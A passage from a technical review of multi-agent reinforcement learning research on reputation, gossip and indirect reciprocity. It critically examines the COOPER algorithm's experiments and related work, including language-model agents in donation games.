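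The experiments show that one agent can learn a reputation-sensitive policy from the environment reward alone when responsive partners exist. Designers can therefore overcome the long delay between a good deed and its reward by improving how an agent assigns credit, without adding a reward for reputation.

Better credit assignment may not help a population that has settled on defection, though. If nobody responds to reputations, the gradient reflects only the cost of giving, so an agent that assigns credit perfectly would learn to defect sooner.

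The smooth version of Stern Judging implies that if everyone gives nothing, reputations can settle at ½, the dead zone where signals don't depend on how much a donor gives. A learner that became generous would then not earn a better reputation.

The method could still help a population that starts with some variety. If enough agents happened to discriminate early on to make cooperation worthwhile, learners that could measure that incentive accurately might respond before those agents stopped discriminating. The method would not change the share of discriminators needed, and each learner's surrogate would have to keep up with the other learners' changing behaviour.

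The reciprocity gradient includes how a partner reacts to a reputation but not how the partner's policy will change as it learns. Other methods, such as LOLA, differentiate through an opponent's next learning step, so an agent can account for how its behaviour affects what others learn. Lin and colleagues did not use these methods as baselines because fixed partners have no learning step.

Experiments in which every agent learns, such as those of Geng and colleagues and those in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, address emergence more directly. The natural next test of the reciprocity gradient would be self-play, which its experiments lack. The test would be most informative if some runs began with random networks and others with networks that had already learned to defect, because a method that succeeded only from random networks might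 still be unable to escape defection.

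## Agents that learn the norm and the policy together

In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues test the strictest version of the question, with no imposed norm and no added reward. They report that a norm and cooperation emerged together. When all ten agents in a population learned with their algorithm, COOPER, they cooperated about 73 percent of the time in the best setting.

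This result is notable because the agents that had to learn their own norm in 2021 defected. But COOPER's agents meet the same partners repeatedly, and the rules they learned do not seem to reward those who help. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that agents can learn to cooperate than that they can discover indirect reciprocity.

### Gossip, action and assessment

Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every agent in the population and shares these scores with its neighbours on a fixed social network. The network affects only this sharing, since agents play the game with partners drawn at random from the whole population. All scores start at 0 in every episode.

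Each step has three stages, each with its own neural network. The gossip network combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours. The policy network then chooses an action based on the partner's updated score and an estimate of the agent's own reputation among its neighbours. Once both players have acted, the assessment network revises the agent's score for that partner, using what both did in this meeting and in their previous one. The new score reaches the neighbours in the next round of gossip.

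An agent can therefore see its own score as well as its partner's, which the 2021 learners may not have been able to do. The scores get their meaning only from how the policies use them and how the assessment networks assign them, since a high score is not defined in advance as good.

### Training in the reverse order

During play, an agent acts before it assesses its partner. During training, Song and colleagues reverse this order and feed the policy the score that the assessment network produced after the meeting. The three networks then form a single chain, and the learning signal from the game's payoff passes back through the policy into both reputation networks. Each agent i minimises the loss

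L = L_env + λ_conf L_conf + λ_ent L_ent.

The first term is the usual policy-gradient objective:

L_env = −Σ Âₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, scores after the meeting).

Here aₜ is the agent's action, oₜ is its observation, and Âₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the agent's critic predicted. The rewards used to compute Âₜ are the game's own payoffs.

This arrangement gives agents a reason to judge their partners, which the 2021 agents lacked. The reputation networks are in effect early layers of the agent's own policy, and neighbours can read their output. An agent learns to score its partners in whatever way helps it choose its own actions. Unlike the reciprocity gradient of Lin and colleagues, the loss does not account for how a published score changes the behaviour of those who read it. Neighbours therefore benefit only if they can use the scores that the agent learned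 to produce for itself.

The reversal also has a drawback. According to the printed formula, an action that did well becomes more likely under the score that follows the meeting, which already depends on the action aₜ, rather than under the score the agent saw when it chose. The update is therefore not the true gradient of the agent's payoff, and learning may stop where an agent could still gain by changing its behaviour.

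The conformity term penalises the gossip network for departing from the neighbours' average opinion:

L_conf = ‖scores after gossip − average of the neighbours' scores‖².

This conformity term would help a population agree on a norm that the environment reward alone might not produce. It would not be an intrinsic reward, because it does not reward agents for cooperating or for being well regarded. However, Song and colleagues set its weight to 0 in self-play, so the self-play results do not depend on it. They use a weight of 0.5 only when a single learner joins agents that already have a norm.

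The entropy term, with a weight of 0.05, is meant to keep the agents' choices random enough that they keep exploring. The sign printed in the paper would make their choices less random, so the code presumably reverses it. Exploration alone does not explain the cooperation, because the baseline learners had the same entropy weight and ended up defecting.

### Cooperation in self-play

In the standard setup, ten agents play episodes of 50 steps. Song and colleagues average results over six runs with different random seeds. Most experiments use a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. The text describes one donor and one recipient per meeting, but in the appendix's worked example, both players act at once and each earns 0.2 when both cooperate, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

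The benefit is only 1.67 times the cost, far below the ratio of 5 at which the 2021 learners failed. The inequality γxb > c from the first section implies that helping is worthwhile only if more than 60 percent of an agent's possible partners discriminate, even when everyone agrees on the labels. Indirect reciprocity should therefore be hard to learn from scratch in this game.

Song and colleagues tested three kinds of network. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have many connections and most agents have few. In a small-world network, agents are mostly connected to those nearby, with some long-distance links. In a fully connected network, everyone hears everyone. Cooperation was highest on the scale-free network and lowest on the fully connected one. On the scale-free network it varied as follows:

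| Setting | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Standard: 10 agents, all scores start at 0 | 73% |
| All scores start at −1 | 56% |
| Scores start at random values | 48% |
| All scores start at 1 | 38% |
| Agents may send false gossip | 47% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |

The starting score has no built-in meaning, yet changing it nearly halved cooperation in the worst case. Song and colleagues suggest that a neutral start works best because scores can then rise or fall, whereas scores that start at 1 can only fall. If so, agents have trouble giving partners different scores when the starting score limits how scores can move. The main experiments use the most favourable of the four starting scores.

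The standard setting also guarantees truthful gossip, because an agent publishes the same scores it uses for its own decisions. Cooperation fell by about a third when agents could manipulate what they shared.

Song and colleagues compared COOPER with plain proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and with LR2, Ren and colleagues' method, which rescales an agent's payoff by its reputation. COOPER cooperated more than both on all three networks. Because LR2 struggles when the cost of helping is high, Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on the fully connected network with c = 0.1, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. COOPER still cooperated more than both, and PPO converged to defection. COOPER also did better than LOLA and Advantage Alignment, two methods that account for how other agents learn. Song and colleagues think these two methods failed to use the reputations among their inputs.

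The self-play comparison omits the Stern Judging learners and the introspective learners because both need a predefined norm. They appear only in the experiments with a single learner.

Song and colleagues say that the PPO agents received the same raw observations as COOPER, with reputation as an extra input. But they removed the networks that produce reputations, so this input may have carried no information in an all-PPO population. They don't say whether the PPO agents could see their last two meetings with a partner, which COOPER's assessment network uses. If the PPO agents couldn't, part of COOPER's lead could come from memory alone.

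The other self-play test was the coin game, in which two agents move around a five-by-five grid and collect coins. An agent gains 1 for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Leaving such a coin therefore resembles a donation, since the agent gives up 1 to spare its partner a loss of 2. COOPER improved cooperation only moderately in this game. Song and colleagues conclude that when cooperation takes several moves, agents need more context than a single score and two remembered meetings.

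### Removing gossip or first-hand assessment

Song and colleagues also trained agents without one of the two reputation networks. When they removed the assessment network, cooperation never emerged. This result is little evidence for or against the value of gossip, because the agents could still share opinions but had no way to score a partner's conduct and so had nothing to base those opinions on.

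Removing the gossip network reduced cooperation considerably but did not eliminate it. Cooperation fell most on the scale-free network. Without gossip, agents know only how a partner has treated them personally, so the remaining cooperation cannot have been indirect reciprocity.

The effect of gossip is the paper's best evidence that reputations matter. But gossip lets an agent both learn how its partner has treated others and estimate its own standing. An experiment that removed only one of these abilities would show whether agents cooperated more because they knew more about their partners or because they could see how others regarded them.

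The ablations do not show how removing the conformity loss would change the results of the experiments that used it. Song and colleagues chose the weight of this loss by trial and error and do not report how a lone learner performs without it.

### The same partners meet again

An agent that remembers its last two meetings with each partner can reward and punish that partner directly. How much this matters depends on how often pairs meet, and the paper describes the matching in two ways. In the main text, two agents play at each step, while in the appendix, every agent does. Song and colleagues also say that each pair meets about five times per episode, which fits only the appendix's description. With ten agents and 50 steps, a pair meets 5.6 times on average if everyone plays at each step and 1.1 times if only one pair does.

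At that rate, about 82 percent of an agent's meetings are with another agent it has already met in the same episode. Unlike the 2021 agents, COOPER's agents can identify their partners, so they can use this history.

Geng and colleagues show that reinforcement learners can reach cooperation from such repeated play alone. They let two Q-learners play the donation game again and again, with each observing what both had done in the previous round. The agents learned a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. Cooperation based on this rule is stable if

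γ > c/(b − c),

where γ now discounts from one meeting with the partner to the next. In COOPER's setting with ten agents, this works out at about 0.92. The right-hand side is 0.25 in the easier donation game, where c = 0.1, so direct reciprocity of this kind could sustain cooperation. In the harder game it is 1.5, which no discount factor can exceed.

Agents that remember two meetings can punish cheating for longer. If a pair in the harder game defects for two meetings after one of them cheats, the cheater gains 0.3 at once but loses 0.2 at each of the next two meetings, a total loss of about 0.35 after discounting. The cheater then ends up worse off, as long as enough meetings remain in the episode. Direct reciprocity could therefore support cooperation in both versions of the game, though only by a small margin in the harder one.

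The results for larger populations fit this explanation. Song and colleagues lengthened the episodes so that each pair still met about five times, but the time between those meetings grew. The third column shows the value of one returned act of help at the pair's next meeting, using the training discount of 0.99 per step, for comparison with the 0.30 in reward that the helper gives up.

| Agents | Average steps between a pair's meetings | Discounted value of help returned by the same partner | Episodes in 30,000 steps | Cooperation |
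|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.46 | 600 | 73% |
| 30 | 29 | 0.39 | 200 | 40% |
| 60 | 59 | 0.31 | 100 | 34% |

The incentive from direct reciprocity almost disappears in a population of 60 agents. If the next partner always knew an agent's reputation and responded to it, the incentive from reputation would be about 0.50 in populations of any size.

Song and colleagues offer a different explanation, that gossip takes longer to spread. News travels about 1.6 links on average in the ten-agent network and about 3 in the largest one. But agents gossip at every step, so three links take only about three steps, far fewer than the 59 steps between a pair's meetings. The delay alone therefore seems too short to matter, though opinions may get distorted as they pass from agent to agent.

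The larger populations also had less opportunity to learn, because their episodes were longer and the algorithm updates the networks after each episode. Over 30,000 steps, a population with short episodes gets six times as many updates as one with long episodes. Training every population for the same number of episodes would test this explanation, and keeping the time between a pair's meetings constant would test the explanation based on direct reciprocity.

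Song and colleagues do not report a control with anonymous or one-time partners, which would separate direct from indirect reciprocity more clearly. With 52 agents, they could run 50 steps in which everyone plays and no pair meets twice. An agent's own experience of a partner would then never help it directly, so any benefit from remembering how others behaved would have to come through gossip.

That test might be difficult for COOPER for a reason besides the loss of direct reciprocity. Its agents learn to assess partners because the assessments help them make their own later decisions. If a partner never returns, an accurate assessment helps only other agents. When Lin and colleagues removed repeat meetings, their learner stopped publishing informative signals, even though its training method could trace how those signals affected others.

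### What the agents learned

The learned behaviour resembles neither kind of reciprocity, so it doesn't indicate which was at work. Song and colleagues show how likely an agent is to cooperate with a partner after each possible sequence of two meetings. On the fully connected network, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with, and to cooperate with partners they had just defected against. Agents following the leading eight norms generally do the opposite, helping a partner that cooperated last time and refusing one that defected.

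Under the rule in the appendix, an agent cooperates if its partner's score is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. Between those values, the probability of cooperation rises with the score. Cooperation lowers a score by about 1, and defection raises it by about the same amount. Two agents that start with scores of 0 therefore both cooperate, which takes both scores to −1. At the next meeting both defect, the scores return to 0 and the cycle repeats. The pair cooperates half the time and earns an average of 0.1 per meeting, half of what constant cooperation would earn.

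Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. They support the claim by showing that one defection brings no gain if the agent then returns to the rule. They do not consider an agent that keeps defecting. In their example, an agent's own action determines how it changes its partner's score, so it alternates between cooperation and defection whatever the partner does. The payoffs against such an agent are:

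| Behaviour | Meeting 1 | Meeting 2 | Meeting 3 | Meeting 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the learned rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Defect once, then follow the rule | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Always defect | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Permanent defection earns two and a half times as much as following the rule, so the rule is not an equilibrium. When the agent discounts future rewards, even the single defection slightly increases its return, because the gain comes before the loss.

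The written description can also be read to mean that an agent's score falls when it cooperates and rises when it defects. A permanent defector would then keep a high score, its partner would cooperate every time, and the defector would earn 0.5 at each meeting.

The two-player example leaves out gossip, which might change the scores in a full population. But gossip can warn others about a defector only if someone gives the defector a worse score. Under the first reading, a partner's conduct does not affect its score, and under the other, helping makes the score worse. The reputational gain from helping, m in the second section's condition γmxb > c, is therefore zero or negative, so reputation would not make helping worthwhile, however many agents responded to it.

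On the scale-free network, hubs behaved much like the agents on the fully connected network. Agents with few connections always cooperated except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time. If they did so half the time, two such agents would cooperate in about 71 percent of their choices, close to the reported average for the whole network. But they would also keep cooperating with a partner who always defected, because mutual cooperation would never occur.

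Song and colleagues interpret these differences as norms adapted to an agent's position in the network, with poorly connected agents relying more on their own experience. That may be so, but the patterns only show how an agent responds to its own past with a partner, not how it treats someone it has heard about but never met, which is the behaviour that defines indirect reciprocity.

Song and colleagues infer from the effect of the starting scores that agents tend to give cooperators higher scores, but in their account of the fully connected network, cooperation lowers scores. Both claims could be true because they concern different networks, but then agents may have learned a recognisable norm on only one of them. Freezing the trained agents and introducing a newcomer with a record of either helping or refusing others would show whether the agents treat helpers better.

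It is unclear why cooperation lasted if defection was more profitable. The reversed training order may keep agents from finding the better response, or they may not have trained long enough. A useful test would be to freeze nine trained agents and train the tenth from scratch with ordinary PPO. If the tenth agent learned to exploit the others, the cooperation would depend on the learning algorithm and not on an incentive that any self-interested learner would respond to.

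### One COOPER agent among rule-based partners

There is better evidence that COOPER can use gossip when its partners already respond to reputations. Song and colleagues tested this by putting one COOPER agent among nine rule-based agents that use a method close to image scoring. These agents raise a partner's score by 0.25 when it cooperates, lower it by 0.25 when it defects, and spread the changes through gossip.

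One group of partners defected unless the learner's reputation score exceeded 0.5. COOPER learned to cooperate until its score passed this threshold and its partners began to cooperate in return. Without gossip, this strategy would hardly have been worthwhile. The learner would have had to help each partner three times, losing 0.9 in total, which would have left two or three meetings in which mutual cooperation would earn back about 0.5. COOPER still earned more than the baselines, which suggests that helping one partner led others to treat it better.

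When the learner occupied a hub, cooperation also spread among the rule-based agents. The learner gave them high scores after mutual cooperation, and gossip carried these scores to other agents, which then began cooperating with one another. One learner at a hub could thus move the population out of defection, but only because the rule-based agents would cooperate with anyone whose score was high enough.

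COOPER also learned to cooperate with agents that copied their partner's last move unless that partner had a poor reputation. In a mixed population, it gave different scores to different types of partner. It exploited those that helped unconditionally by cooperating with them slightly less, but not enough to ruin its reputation with the rest.

These experiments included the baselines based on Stern Judging and on introspection. The comparison with Stern Judging may be unfair, because the version that Song and colleagues describe assigns a bad reputation only for cooperation between agents with unequal reputations. Agents can then refuse a good partner without penalty, so they have little reason to help.

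As in Lin and colleagues' work, the learner only has to find a best response to partners that already share a norm. The conformity loss makes this easier by moving the learner's opinions closer to those of its partners.

### Other experiments with learned or shared assessments

Few other self-play experiments make agents learn how to judge one another without changing the reward. Anastassacos and colleagues found no cooperation. Ren and colleagues found it in an easy Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may have depended on a bonus for reputation. COOPER is therefore the strongest positive result so far, and a replication that excluded repeat meetings would be valuable evidence.

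Later work has made the flow of information more realistic, but the designer again sets the norm. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, point out that COOPER's network never changes and that its games have only two players. Their agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in randomly redrawn groups, or move around a shared orchard in Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if players pick too many. Agents exchange opinions with others nearby, and each opinion becomes the neighbourhood average.

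Wu and Silva vary how widely opinions spread, comparing private opinions, local gossip and a reputation known to everyone. They find that this affects cooperation in both games, and that spreading reputations makes the agents in Harvest more peaceful and less likely to exhaust the apples. But a fixed rule determines which acts count as good, and an agent's reputation is part of its reward. The experiments therefore show what gossip does once agents have a reason to care about it, but not whether agents could develop that reason themselves.

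Chiva Gil's planned gossip experiments would come closer to the missing test if they kept the one-off meetings and unaltered reward used for the first results, especially if the agents also had to learn what to say about one another.

### Language models that already know how to gossip

Agents built on large language models can sustain cooperation among strangers, but they start with knowledge from pretraining. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had such agents play a donation game in which no pair met twice. After each donation decision, the recipient could publish a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers did not train the models on the game. They told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff and gave it the public messages and its own past experiences.

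Without gossip, agents based on six of the eight models never cooperated, and those based on the other two cooperated 8 and 36 percent of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60 to 100 percent. The experiment rules out direct reciprocity as an explanation for this difference more clearly than COOPER's does, because a recipient never had a chance to repay the same donor.

The models, however, had learned from human text what praise and criticism mean and why people care about their reputations. The instructions also reminded them that future partners might act on past messages. Zhu and colleagues tested how much a shared language matters by replacing the messages with a 0 or a 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when they did not tell the models which number was positive, which left the models with the same labelling problem as the Q-learners.

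Language models also come with social norms. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) extracts these by asking models to judge many versions of the same donation-game situations and combining the answers into a social norm. A population of such models therefore starts with norms for assigning reputations, whereas COOPER's networks start with random weights.

One way to limit this advantage is to use norms that the models cannot have encountered before. *NormGym* (2026) does this by placing a newcomer in a simulated community with a deliberately arbitrary hidden rule, which the newcomer has to work out from how others behave and what they punish. But the community already follows the rule when the newcomer arrives, so the task doesn't test whether a population can create a norm.
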